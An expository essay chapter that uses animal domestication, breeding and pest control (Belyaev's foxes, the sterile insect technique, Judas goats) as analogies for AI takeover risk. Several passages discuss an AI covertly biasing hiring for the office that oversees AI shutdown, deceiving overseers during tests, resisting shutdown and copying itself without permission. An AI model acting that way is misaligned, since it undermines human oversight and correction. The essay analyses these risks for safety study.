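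Reliance on a service becomes a means of control when someone can make the service depend on what the user does. People may rely on a map app that gives everyone the same directions, but the app would give its maker a means of control if it gave better directions to the maker's supporters. Companies usually decide whom present AI products serve and how well, so any leverage belongs to the companies. An AI system would have this leverage only if it could make those decisions itself and used them to pursue a goal of its own. Many agents can already make some of these decisions, since they choose how to carry out the tasks people give them. Neither the colonoscopy studies nor the research on attachment found an AI system using people's dependence to make them do something.

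People can more easily check whether they could stop relying on AI, and they can do so before anything goes wrong. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it was concerned that constant autopilot use was weakening their skills. A hospital can schedule days without its AI tools, and a bank can have staff make a sample of lending decisions themselves to learn whether it could keep lending if it suddenly had to work without AI. These tests cost money every time and will look wasteful for as long as the AI works.

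## Control through selection

Breeding changes how animals react, while fences, dogs and buckets of feed rely on the reactions animals already have. Later generations may therefore need less fencing and chasing. Breeding is slow, but the changes last because animals inherit them, so nobody has to teach them to each new generation.

Farmers control reproduction mostly by controlling the males, since a herd needs few of them. One bull can serve about thirty cows in a season. A farmer who castrates the male calves and buys a good bull has chosen half the genes of every future calf, without making any decision about the cows. Castration also makes males calmer, which is why so many riding horses are geldings.

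Artificial insemination lets breeders use far fewer males, because one bull's semen can fill hundreds of doses, which keep for decades when frozen. A Holstein bull called Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, born in 1962, had about 16,000 daughters and more than two million great-granddaughters. Breeders wanted him because his daughters gave a lot of milk. He also carried a mutation that kills calves in the womb if they inherit it from both parents, and geneticists later estimated that it had killed around half a million calves.

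### The breeder's equation

Breeders use a short formula to predict how far a trait will move in one generation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S* is how far the selected parents' average is above that of the population they came from. *h*² is the heritability of the trait, roughly the share of the differences between individuals that parents pass on through their genes. *R* is the response, or how far the offspring's average moves.

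Suppose a herd gives 8,000 litres of milk per cow a year, and the farmer breeds only from animals rated, from their genes and records, at an average of 9,000. *S* is then 1,000 litres. If the heritability is 0.3, the daughters will average about 8,300 litres. The other 700 litres came from things like good feed and luck, which calves don't inherit. If the heritability were zero, breeding from the best animals wouldn't raise the daughters' yield.

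The formula covers a single generation. Heritability depends on the population and its living conditions, and strong selection gradually uses up the differences it acts on. The response per year also depends on how soon the offspring can breed.

### The farm foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness, in an experiment that his colleague Lyudmila Trut later led. The experiment started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. About 5% of the males and 20% of the females became parents in each generation (Kistner, Zink and colleagues, 2021, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*). To test a young fox, an experimenter put a gloved hand into its cage and recorded how it reacted. The foxes had no training and little other contact with people, so that the researchers would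 select for inherited tameness as far as possible (Shilton, Breski and colleagues, 2020, *Human Social Evolution*).

These fractions are enough for a rough prediction. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5% of males are on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how much individuals differ. For men's height it is about 7 centimetres.) The tamest 20% of females are 1.40 above it. Each parent contributes half the genes, so *S* is the average of the two, or 1.73. With an illustrative heritability of 0.3,

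*R* = 0.3 × 1.73 ≈ 0.52

or about half a standard deviation per generation. If the trait were men's height, that would be some 3.5 centimetres each time. The males account for about 60% of the gain, because the selection among them is stricter.

The foxes changed quickly. One called Ember was wagging his tail in the fourth generation, according to Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog* (2017). By the sixth, Trut had added a new top class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. The table gives the share of foxes in this class. The first two figures come from Undark, the next two from Trut as quoted in *Domesticated red fox* (2020), and the last from her account in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*.

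| Generation | Share in the elite class | Implied average, compared with the elite threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 2.1 standard deviations below |
| 7 | 10% | 1.3 below |
| 10 | 18% | 0.9 below |
| 20 | 35% | 0.4 below |
| Recent | about 70% | 0.5 above |

The right-hand column is a rough calculation that assumes tameness follows a bell curve with a constant spread and that the standard for "elite" did not change. On those assumptions, average tameness rose by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation per generation between the sixth and tenth generations, but by only about a twentieth per generation over the next ten. That is slower than the formula predicted. The team occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to avoid inbreeding, which would have slightly reduced tameness, and there was probably less variation left to select from.

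The researchers also gave cubs from tame mothers to aggressive ones to raise, and the reverse. The cubs grew up to behave like their genetic parents, as Simpson (2020) describes in *Fear and Foxes*. This is good evidence that breeding had changed the foxes and that they hadn't simply learned tameness from their mothers.

### Were the foxes wild to begin with?

The experiment, famous as a re-run of domestication, started with farmed foxes rather than wild ones. They descended from foxes on Prince Edward Island in Canada, which fur farmers had valued for their coats and because they would breed in captivity. By 1959 people had been farming these foxes for at least fifty years. Kathryn Lord and her colleagues pointed this out in a critique of the experiment, and added that the team had started with a small number of unusually friendly foxes, whose other traits would have spread through the population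 by chance.

Kistner and colleagues tested part of the criticism by measuring 73 skulls from the experiment's tame foxes, its unselected farm foxes, and wild foxes mostly from eastern Canada. Both farm groups' skulls differed in shape from the wild skulls about three times as much as they differed from each other. The wild foxes had relatively larger braincases, by about 7%. Most of the change in the farm foxes' skulls therefore came from something other than Belyaev's selection for tameness. However, trappers had caught most of the wild foxes before 1900, so diet and other conditions may account for some of the difference.

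The result about behaviour still holds, since the tame and unselected foxes came from the same farm stock and only the selected ones became eager for human company. But starting with farm foxes gave Belyaev a head start. Someone who began with freshly trapped foxes would first have had to find some that would breed in a cage.

### The domestication syndrome

The tame foxes also developed floppy ears, curly tails and white patches. Many domesticated mammals have some of these traits, along with shorter snouts, smaller teeth and smaller brains than their wild relatives. Biologists call these traits together domestication syndrome, but disagree about its cause and even whether it exists.

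The neural crest hypothesis, which Adam Wilkins and colleagues proposed in 2014, traces the whole set of traits to one group of cells in the embryo. These neural crest cells migrate and help to form pigment cells, parts of the skull and ears, and the inner part of the adrenal glands, which produces adrenaline. Breeders who select for tameness may be favouring animals that have a weaker fear response because they have slightly fewer or slower neural crest cells. White patches and floppy ears would then be side effects.

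Gleeson and Wilson (2023), however, argue in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* that no shared mechanism is needed to explain why domesticated species change in similar ways. Wild males have to fight rivals and attract females, which favours large, aggressive and well-armed animals. Once a keeper chooses the mates, these traits lose most of their advantage. Females get steadier food and face fewer predators, but they are also more stressed in pregnancy. Similar changes in breeding conditions would tend to produce similar changes in the animals, whatever genes were involved.

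Studies of dogs, cats, horses and camels have found signs of past selection on genes related to the neural crest. This supports the neural crest explanation less than it seems to, because these cells contribute to so many organs that almost any large change in an animal is likely to involve them. No two domesticated species have exactly the same set of traits, which also counts against a single mechanism. The fox results are difficult for both sides to explain. All the lines lived in cages with mates that people had chosen, so disrupted breeding alone can't explain why the tame line looked different. But a line that the researchers bred for aggression also developed some white spots, which would be unexpected if tameness caused the spots.

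Whichever explanation is right, breeders get traits they didn't select for. According to *Self domestication and the evolution of language* (Thomas and Kirby, 2018), Japanese breeders have selected the Bengalese finch for white plumage for 250 years, and in that time its song has changed remarkably and come to depend more on learning. Darwin distinguished "methodical" selection, in which a breeder has a result in mind, from "unconscious" selection, in which people change a population without intending to. If Gleeson and Wilson are right, just keeping animals is enough to start unconscious selection.

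### Why nobody rides zebras

People domesticated horses and donkeys but not zebras, although Dutch and German settlers in Africa apparently tried. The geographer Jared Diamond blamed the zebra's vicious temper. He listed six obstacles to domestication, including slow growth, reluctance to breed in captivity and a tendency to panic, and argued that any one of them rules a species out.

Lists like this are plausible, but nobody had tested them until recently. *Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?* (Steklis, Peñaherrera-Aguirre et al., 2024) compared hoofed species on body size, herd living, breadth of diet and reaction to people, accounting for how closely the species are related. Only reaction to people made a significant difference to whether a species was domesticated. The study measured this reaction by whether a species is prone to capture myopathy, a condition in which the stress of being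 chased or handled damages an animal's muscles, including the heart.

One proposed explanation is that zebras remained vulnerable to capture myopathy because they continued to live among many large predators, where an animal that puts everything into escape is more likely to survive. The ancestors of horses would have lost this vulnerability as predators became scarcer in northern Eurasia. The reconstruction is tentative, and capture myopathy is only a proxy for how a species responds to people in general. But it does explain how people could have domesticated the horse and not the very similar zebra, since breeders can't select among animals that die when caught.

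People can control individual animals even when they fail to breed the species. Indian rulers hunted with tame cheetahs for centuries, but they had to keep catching wild ones because cheetahs rarely bred in captivity.

### Breeding people

Six generations took about six years in the foxes but would take around 160 years in humans, whose generations last about 27 years. To apply the same selection to people, a breeder would have to keep 95% of men and 80% of women from having children in every generation. An AI system able to enforce that would already have decisive power over humanity. An AI might therefore breed people on this scale after a takeover, but could hardly use breeding to achieve one. In the forum post *Are we the Wolves now?*, the imagined AI that breeds people to be docile is also already dominant when it starts.

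Gentler selection would attract less attention but achieve very little. Suppose an AI system arranged for more docile people to have slightly more children, so that parents were on average a tenth of a standard deviation more docile than the population. At a heritability of 0.3, docility would increase by 0.03 standard deviations per generation, or 0.18 after six generations (about 160 years). An equivalent change in height would be just over a centimetre.

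Choosing among embryos is faster than waiting for differences in family size to change a population, but it also has limits. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that picking the best of ten embryos by their genetic scores would add about 2.5 centimetres of height, or about 2.5 IQ points, over the average embryo. Editing genes directly might do more, but the children would still have to grow up before they made any difference.

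People have tried to control each other's reproduction. During the twentieth century, American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. The victims suffered terrible harm, but they were far too small a share of the population for this to change its average traits. Darwin wrote that no group of people had ever subjugated another completely enough to select them, even unconsciously, for their usefulness to their masters. The only attempt at deliberate matching he mentioned was by the Prussian kings, who wanted tall soldiers for their guard.

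### Unplanned effects on human evolution

AI could still influence human evolution without anyone planning it. Evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks examined this in a 2024 paper for *The Quarterly Review of Biology*, which he summarises in *Smaller brains?* (Daily Maverick, 2025). His model is the early domestication of wolves, when people chased off or killed the most reactive ones without meaning to breed a tamer animal.

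Brooks suggests that brains might shrink if AI takes over more of the work of remembering, and that people might become more solitary if artificial companions satisfy them. He acknowledges that this is speculative and calls predicting evolution "a mug's game". Such changes would also be extremely slow. *Pan-Evo* notes that genetic variants for small brains are usually rare and recessive, so selection might need thousands of generations to make them much more common.

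He also suggests that if some people spend so much time with attention-grabbing software that they have fewer children, the ability to resist such software might become more common. If AI harms the people who are easiest to influence, they will have fewer descendants, whereas a breeder who wanted people to be easy to control would want them to have more.

Software already has some influence over who meets whom. Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues found that 39% of heterosexual couples in the United States who met in 2017 had met online, often through apps that rank the profiles users see. But pairing is only part of what a breeder does. To change the average of a trait, an app would also have to affect which people have more children.

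Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes a closer link. If parents copied the algorithms on their AI devices onto their children's devices, selection could act on families and their AI together, because some combinations would do better than others and children would inherit both parts.

### Self-domestication

Some biologists think that prehistoric humans domesticated themselves by selecting against aggression. People are less prone than chimpanzees to sudden, angry violence, and they have flatter faces and smaller teeth than earlier humans, much as dogs do compared with wolves. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that once people could talk and plan together, they killed men who bullied everyone else, so over many generations fewer children inherited such tempers.

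In self-domestication, the members of a group, rather than an outside breeder, do the selecting when they decide whom to marry, exclude or kill. Bonobos may be a parallel case, since alliances of females seem to have kept aggressive males in check. Thomas and Kirby think that self-domestication also helped make language possible. They compare humans to dogs, which are unusually good at noticing when a person's gesture is meant for them.

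Shilton and colleagues reject the comparison with domestic animals. They argue that humans gained better control over their emotions rather than simply becoming less aggressive. Humans can suppress anger or summon it as the situation requires, and they are very capable of planned violence. This seems a better description of a species that can live peacefully day to day and also organise wars. Domestication also usually goes with smaller brains. Human brains grew during most of the period in question, although they have shrunk by about 10% in the last 10,000 years.

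If either account is right, the rules of human groups can influence which people leave descendants. An AI system that changed those rules could in principle redirect this selection, but genetic change would still take thousands of years. The system could affect people's behaviour much sooner by changing who succeeds within a lifetime.

### Selecting people for jobs

Selection for a job takes weeks, and it doesn't depend on heritability. An employer who wants careful staff can hire people who are already careful. The nearest equivalent of the breeder's equation is

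gain = accuracy × selected applicants' advantage in score

where accuracy is the correlation between the score and the trait that the employer wants. If an employer hires the top 10% of applicants using a score with an accuracy of 0.5, the new staff will be nearly 0.9 standard deviations above the average applicant. That is more than the foxes would gain in one generation in the example above, and the employer can repeat it at the next round of hiring.

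AI already does some of this work on a large scale. In a 2025 ruling in a lawsuit over alleged age discrimination, a US judge noted that, according to the software company Workday, its tools had been used to reject 1.1 billion job applications. That figure doesn't show how many of the rejections an AI system decided. When many employers use the same product, a quirk in its scoring can count against an applicant at all of them.

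AI interviewers can produce good results. *Voice AI in Firms* (Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, 2025) studied 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment firm randomly assigned them to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer, or a choice between the two, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, and those who took the job were more likely to still be there after a month. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% chose the AI.

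*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models comparing CVs tended to prefer those they had written themselves to those written by people. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants whose CV was written by the model screening them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own.

Nothing suggests that the models did this to gain users. Still, such a preference rewards people for using a particular model, and applicants who hear about it will probably switch. The selection then also steers people, who change their behaviour in advance to avoid rejection. The foxes couldn't do this because they didn't know the gloved hand was a test.

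The positions that matter most for a takeover would be those with authority over AI. Suppose a government department uses an AI system to rank candidates for the office that decides whether to shut such systems down. A slight preference for candidates who trust AI would be hard to notice in any single appointment, but over ten years it could change the makeup of the whole office. No study has found an AI system selecting people in order to advance a goal of its own, but a system would have the opportunity to do so wherever people accept its rankings without checking them.

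### Ideas and institutions

Ideas spread when people repeat them, so a recommender that decides which posts people see affects which ideas spread. AI models increasingly make such choices for people too. In *AI–AI bias*, Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of descriptions of the same kind of product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by an AI. The models chose the AI-written description more often than people did. If AI assistants do more of people's shopping and reading, sellers who write their own descriptions may lose sales without knowing why.

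Competition may remove the firms that pay to stay independent of AI, much as selection removes independent people in Lo and Zhao's model, even if most managers would have preferred to be cautious. This isn't control by AI, because no AI system has to choose which firms survive, but it could leave few institutions able to resist if an AI system later tried to take control.

### When people select AI

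At present, people also decide which AI systems survive. Developers choose which models to release, customers choose which ones to use, and regulators can ban some of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares these choices to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. Training a single model is more like the development of one animal.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich disagree about whether this selection makes AI safer. Both sides accept the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. AI systems meet all three, since there are many of them, developers build new ones from old ones, and some get copied much more than others.

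*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will favour selfish AI. Companies and armies that delegate more to AI will beat those that delegate less. AI systems with weaker constraints will have an advantage, because a system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has options that one told "never break the law" lacks. Systems that deceive their overseers or make themselves hard to switch off will also tend to last longer. This could happen fast, since AI generations can be very short.

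In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks has described evolution in the wild, whereas AI is more like a domestic animal because people control its reproduction. Dogs also went through fierce selection, but most became gentle because people killed dogs that bit or kept them from breeding. Developers can likewise be expected to weed out models that show signs of deceit or power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, because the result depends on what the breeder wants. An army could breed AI for killing, just as people have bred dogs for fighting.

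They reasonably answer the point about competition with the example of airlines, which compete fiercely but have become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators enforce standards. Nuclear power has also become safer. Hendrycks would have to explain why AI would become more dangerous instead.

The two sides partly mean different things by "selfish". Boudry and Friederich mean an agent that has its own survival among its goals, whatever its designers want. Hendrycks counts almost anything that helps an AI system spread at people's expense, with or without intent. His examples include a program that makes users addicted and an AI that puts people out of work. It is easier to show that competition favours selfishness in this broad sense, but that would not show that competition produces agents that want power.

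The main disagreement is about who does the selecting. Boudry names designers, programmers, consumers and regulators in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a shorter version of his argument published by Human Progress. He assumes that these people know roughly what they are getting and are free to refuse it. Hendrycks thinks they have much less choice than it seems. A manager who picks the AI system that keeps the company in business is passing on competitive pressure, and a more scrupulous manager's company may soon fail. He therefore sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection here.

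Dog breeding gives some support to both Boudry and Hendrycks. Dogs rarely attack their owners, as Boudry would expect. But buyers also like flat faces, and breeders who supply them have produced dogs that struggle to breathe, which nobody wanted. People select well against a fault when they can see it and it bothers them. An air crash is impossible to miss, but flattery by an AI is much harder to notice, and users tend to reward it. The evidence so far favours Hendrycks on this point.

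A fault may also be hard to see because the system hides it. An AI system that understood how people were selecting it could behave well during tests, which no fox could do. Boudry and Friederich object that this is circular as an explanation of how selfishness evolves, since a system would already need selfish aims to hide them. They are right, but such aims could arise by accident in training, and selection for good behaviour in tests would then preserve the systems that hid them best. Boudry and Friederich don't rule this out, but set it aside because it wouldn't be Darwinian evolution. That is a fair limit for their paper, but it does little to ease concerns about takeover.

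### An experiment with a market

Most of this dispute has relied on analogies, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment. Twenty AI agents solved arithmetic problems in a simulated market for 25 rounds. All of them used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using altered copies of the five most profitable survivors' prompts.

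In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. They came to use about half as many tokens, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The model needs to write out its working to get long sums right, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. Breeding for milk spread Chief's lethal mutation in much the same way.

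The agents didn't know the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't have been scheming. In a comparison group with random removals and no money, accuracy moved towards 67%, so the way the researchers altered the prompts can't explain the collapse. They ran each version ten times.

Hendrycks can rightly point out that the market produced something harmful that none of its rules required. Boudry can rightly reply that the researchers controlled reproduction throughout, and that the other payment rule gave excellent results. Someone who sets the terms of a market can get good AI from it, but only by paying for everything that matters, including qualities that seem unrelated to the price. The experiment doesn't show that markets produce power-seeking agents. The researchers also used simple sums so that they would know in advance which traits were linked, whereas the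 links in real products may be unexpected.

### AI that goes feral

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry agree with their critic Boudry that AI would be dangerous if people lost control of its reproduction. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control the copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think evolvable AI may soon emerge from current trends. Boudry accepts the distinction in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) but thinks they exaggerate how near the danger is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to put off affordable measures against serious harm.

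Boudry and Friederich argue that people are still in charge because GPT-4 didn't compete in the wild and produce GPT-5 by itself. How long that remains true depends on how much of the designing, testing and releasing of new models people hand over to AI. They also argue that an AI clever enough to escape would probably plan its own development, so blind selection would have little effect on it. Whether or not they are right about that, people would have lost control of its reproduction.

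AI that copied itself without permission would be much harder to manage than a bad model that a company can withdraw from its own servers in an afternoon. Someone would have to find and delete the copies spreading on other people's machines, and the copies that were hardest to find would be left to multiply.

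## Pest control and the limits of suppression

Rat-catchers have much the same problem, because the rats that survive one round of poison are the ones that breed before the next. But suppression, unlike the other routes of control, needs no cooperation from the animals. A rider needs a horse that can keep its own balance, and a breeder needs animals that will mate in captivity, but someone who lays poison only has to know where the rats run and what they eat. Suppression also yields much less, since farmers get milk, wool or transport from the animals they control, while poisoning rats only gets rid of them.

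### Poisoned bait

Rats are suspicious of anything new. A rat may ignore a strange food on its usual path for days, then nibble a little. If it falls ill, it avoids that taste from then on. The psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues showed in the 1960s that rats can make this connection even when the illness starts more than an hour after the meal. Because of this learned avoidance, called bait shyness, a rat that survives a small dose of a fast poison will seldom touch the same bait again, so a second night of baiting kills far fewer rats than the first.

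Rat-catchers used to overcome rats' wariness of unfamiliar food by putting out harmless food for several days, until the rats trusted it, and only then adding the poison. Anticoagulants made that unnecessary. The first widely used one, warfarin, went on sale around 1950. It stops the body from recycling vitamin K, which blood needs to clot, so the rat dies of internal bleeding some days after it starts eating the bait. The rat feels well after its first few meals, so it keeps eating, and when it falls ill it doesn't connect the illness with the bait.

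Rats don't warn each other about poison. Bennett Galef and his colleagues found that a rat that smells a food on another rat's breath becomes keener to eat it, even if the other rat is ill. This habit is usually sensible, because food that another rat has just eaten is probably safe, but it can lead a whole colony to eat a slow-acting poison.

Warfarin worked extremely well for less than ten years. In 1958, rats on a Scottish farm were surviving it because they had a mutation in the gene for the enzyme that warfarin blocks, a gene that geneticists identified in 2004. Poisoning had killed the other rats and left these to breed, so farmers had selected for resistance without meaning to. Chemists produced stronger anticoagulants in the 1970s, but some rats and mice now resist several of those too. Ying Song and colleagues reported in 2011 that some European house mice had acquired resistance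 by interbreeding with another species, the Algerian mouse. Because the poison acts slowly, individual rats don't learn to avoid it, but the population can still evolve resistance.

### Judas goats

A Judas goat is a goat that hunters catch, fit with a radio collar and release. Goats dislike being alone, so the Judas goat looks for others, and the hunters follow the signal. They shoot its companions but leave it alive to find more. Like herding, the method exploits the animals' attraction to each other.

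The best-known example is Project Isabela, which the Galápagos National Park and the Charles Darwin Foundation launched in 1997 to rid several islands of feral goats that were destroying the native plants. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) reports that the project's two largest campaigns removed more than 140,000 goats for $10.5 million.

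| | Santiago | Isabela |
|---|---|---|
| Goats killed from helicopters | 12,192 | 55,657 |
| Goats killed by hunters on the ground | 66,213 | 2,637 |
| Goats killed in Judas goat operations | 1,174 | 4,524 |
| Total | 79,579 | 62,818 |
| Duration | 64 months | 24 months |
| Cost per goat | $81 | $65 |

Judas goats account for a small part of each total, but hunters needed them to find the last goats. A project member quoted by National Geographic recalls that removing the first 90% of the goats on Isabela was fairly easy. The rest learned to hide, and crews flew around in an expensive helicopter without seeing any. On Santiago, most goats cost between $10 and $100 each to remove, but the last thousand cost $2 million in total, and the very last cost more than $10,000 each. According to The Nature Conservancy's *Recovery* (2019), the final 5% were as difficult to remove as the first 95%.

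On Isabela, the team released over 700 Judas goats in three months. Some were sterilised females kept in heat for long periods to attract males. Over 465 days, helicopter crews checked on the Judas goats 5,470 times and shot 3,439 goats found with them. When monitoring ended in 2006, the team left 266 Judas goats on the island to reveal any goats they had missed. On Pinta, a smaller island nearby, the authorities had earlier made the mistake of announcing, in 1985 and again in 1990, that the goats were gone, and hunters didn't remove the last ones until 1999.

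### Knipling's model

The sterile insect technique uses a pest's own mating to reduce its numbers. A factory raises huge numbers of the insect, sterilises them, usually with radiation, and releases them. A wild female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that don't hatch. The American entomologist Edward Knipling thought of the method in the 1930s for use against the New World screwworm, a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of living animals, where the larvae eat the flesh. A female screwworm mates only once, so one sterile male can prevent her from ever having offspring.

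Long (2019), in *Sterile Insect Technique for the Elimination of Screwworm Flies*, sets out Knipling's model, which amounts to

*N*′ = *R* × *N*² / (*N* + *S*)

*N* is the number of wild males, which the model assumes is also the number of wild females. *S* is the number of sterile males released in each generation. *R* is the factor by which the population would grow in a generation without sterile males, and *N*′ is the number of wild males in the next generation. If females can't tell fertile males from sterile ones, a fraction *N*/(*N* + *S*) of them will mate with a fertile male. Multiplying that fraction by the number of females, *N*, and by *R* gives *N*′.

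*Historical applications of induced sterilisation in field populations of mosquitoes* (Dame, Curtis and colleagues, 2009) gives an example that starts with a million wild males, nine million sterile males and an *R* of 5.

| Generation | Wild males | Sterile males for each wild male |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 9 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 18 |
| 3 | about 131,600 | 68 |
| 4 | about 9,500 | about 950 |
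| 5 | about 50 | about 180,000 |
| 6 | none | |

The decline speeds up because the factory keeps releasing nine million males while the wild ones become scarcer. An insecticide that killed 90% of each generation before it bred would also halve the population in the first generation. But it would only halve the population again in each later generation, so elimination would take about twenty generations. *Sex or poison?* describes this growing advantage as one of the attractions of sterile males.

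For the population to fall at all, *N*′ must be smaller than *N*, which means that

*S* > (*R* − 1) × *N*

In the example, that is more than four million sterile males. With 3.9 million, the wild population grows slightly, to about 1,020,000, and later releases of the same size have even less effect. With 4.1 million, the population disappears in eleven generations instead of five. Both successful campaigns use about 45 million sterile males in total, so releasing them faster saves time without using more insects.

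Releasing sterile males is harder in practice than in theory. Factory-reared males are often worse than wild ones at finding and winning females, and if they are half as good, the factory has to release twice as many. Thinning out a crowded population can also help the survivors. In one experiment with mosquitoes in Florida, *R* rose to 10, twice its normal maximum, once the larvae had more room. That would raise the number of sterile males needed per wild male from over four to over nine. In India, females that had already mated flew in from outside the test area, and no number of sterile males could affect the eggs they were carrying.

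A 1971 trial at a lake in El Salvador shows how much timing matters. Researchers started releasing sterile mosquitoes just before the end of the dry season, when the wild ones were scarce and breeding slowly. They had only about two sterile males for each wild one, but after five months they could find no mosquitoes there. A later, larger trial began badly because males that spent two or three days in cages before release mated poorly. With a better strain and additional measures against larvae, it cut the population by 97% in four months. The researchers then stopped because their funding had run out and the country was sliding into civil conflict.

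### The screwworm's return

Eradicating the screwworm from North America took more than forty years. Sterile flies first eliminated it from the Caribbean island of Curaçao in 1954. Releases began in Florida in 1957 and in Texas in 1962, and by 1966 the United States considered itself free of the fly, but confirmed cases jumped from 473 in 1971 to about 95,000 in 1972. The sterile flies had also adapted to life in the factory and were mating less well in the wild, until the programme replaced them with fresh wild stock. The campaign then continued south through Mexico and Central America to Panama, where constant releases of sterile flies kept the screwworm from returning from South America.

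In 2023 the screwworm got through this barrier. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Mexico and Central America had recorded more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people. The first case in the United States came on 3 June 2026. In July, David Taylor, an entomologist who had worked on the screwworm for years, warned that US case numbers probably wouldn't stay low. At the end of August the US total was only 48, with four new cases that month, and Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins contrasted this with early predictions of disaster. But *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* (Charles, 2026) reports more than 100 US cases in November alone, over half of all those since June. The US outbreak is still very small compared with that of 1972.

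The screwworm response doesn't have enough sterile flies. KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* reports that the United States once released 500 million a week, then let the plants close after the threat had passed. Taylor attributed the closures to "overconfidence". Rollins estimated that driving back the screwworm would take 400 to 500 million sterile flies a week, when the only plant in the hemisphere was making 100 million. A second plant opened in southern Mexico in June 2026, and a larger one in Texas, due in April 2027, should add 300 million a week. *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reports that the shortage was still hampering the response in late November.

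Knipling's inequality helps explain why closing the plants to save money proved so expensive. As long as few wild flies reached the barrier, a modest number of sterile flies was enough to stop them. Once the wild population had grown and spread, the same number of sterile flies no longer exceeded (*R* − 1) times its size.

### Rats on islands and rats in cities

Attempts to eradicate pests from islands usually succeed. In a 2022 review, Dena Spatz and colleagues counted 1,550 attempts to remove invasive vertebrates from 998 islands and found that 88% succeeded. Many of these attempts targeted rats, including one that cleared them from New Zealand's 11,300-hectare Campbell Island.

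City authorities fight the same species with far less success. In a 2025 study of 16 cities, Jonathan Richardson and colleagues found that rat numbers had risen in 11, and more steeply where the climate had warmed faster. The data came from inspections and public complaints, so the exact trends are uncertain, but nobody claims to have cleared a large city of rats. In Baltimore in the 1940s, David Davis and colleagues found that rats typically refilled a poisoned city block within about a year. Environment design, in this case removing rubbish and repairing buildings, kept the numbers down for longer than poisoning did.

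In 1995, Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien proposed conditions for eradicating a vertebrate pest. Hunters must be able to remove the animals faster than they breed, even when few are left. Every breeding animal must be at risk, and no new ones can arrive from outside. The last two conditions aren't met in a city, because rats live in sewers and private cellars that no rat-catcher visits, and new ones come in from the next street.

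Isolation matters a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. The Canadian province of Alberta has remained almost free of rats since the 1950s by patrolling a strip along its eastern border and killing the rats that cross. Mountains, cold and thinly settled country protect its other sides, so Alberta is partly isolated, but rats would have settled there long ago if the patrols had stopped.

Even on a small island, a single rat can be hard to catch. In an experiment in New Zealand, the ecologist James Russell and colleagues released a rat with a radio collar on an island of 9.5 hectares and tried to catch it. It avoided their traps and dogs, swam 400 metres to another island, and stayed free for 18 weeks.

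Hunters also benefit when their prey breeds slowly. Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, died out within 27 years of Europeans discovering it in 1741 because it bred too slowly to replace the animals sailors killed for meat. Benedict (2021), in *Sterile Insect Technique*, points out that mosquitoes, by contrast, tend to violate Knipling's conditions for a suitable target because they are very numerous and reproduce fast. But rats also breed quickly, and island campaigns still get rid of them, so slow breeding seems to matter less than isolation.

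### Why resistance depends on persistence

Insects have repeatedly evolved resistance to the poisons used to suppress them. Houseflies became resistant to DDT within a few years of its introduction in the 1940s. The World Health Organization found that 78 of the 88 countries with malaria that provided data had detected resistance to at least one class of insecticide in malaria-carrying mosquitoes between 2010 and 2020.

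Insects could in principle resist sterile males too, if females evolved to avoid them, but this has rarely happened. *The sterile insect technique is protected from evolution of mate discrimination* uses a mathematical model to suggest why. A female fly that avoids sterile males still needs a fertile one, and the rest of the population produces fewer and fewer of them. Once sterile males outnumber fertile ones by hundreds to one, even she will probably end up with a sterile mate. A poison-resistant rat, by contrast, survives the poison however many other rats die, and probably finds more food when they do.

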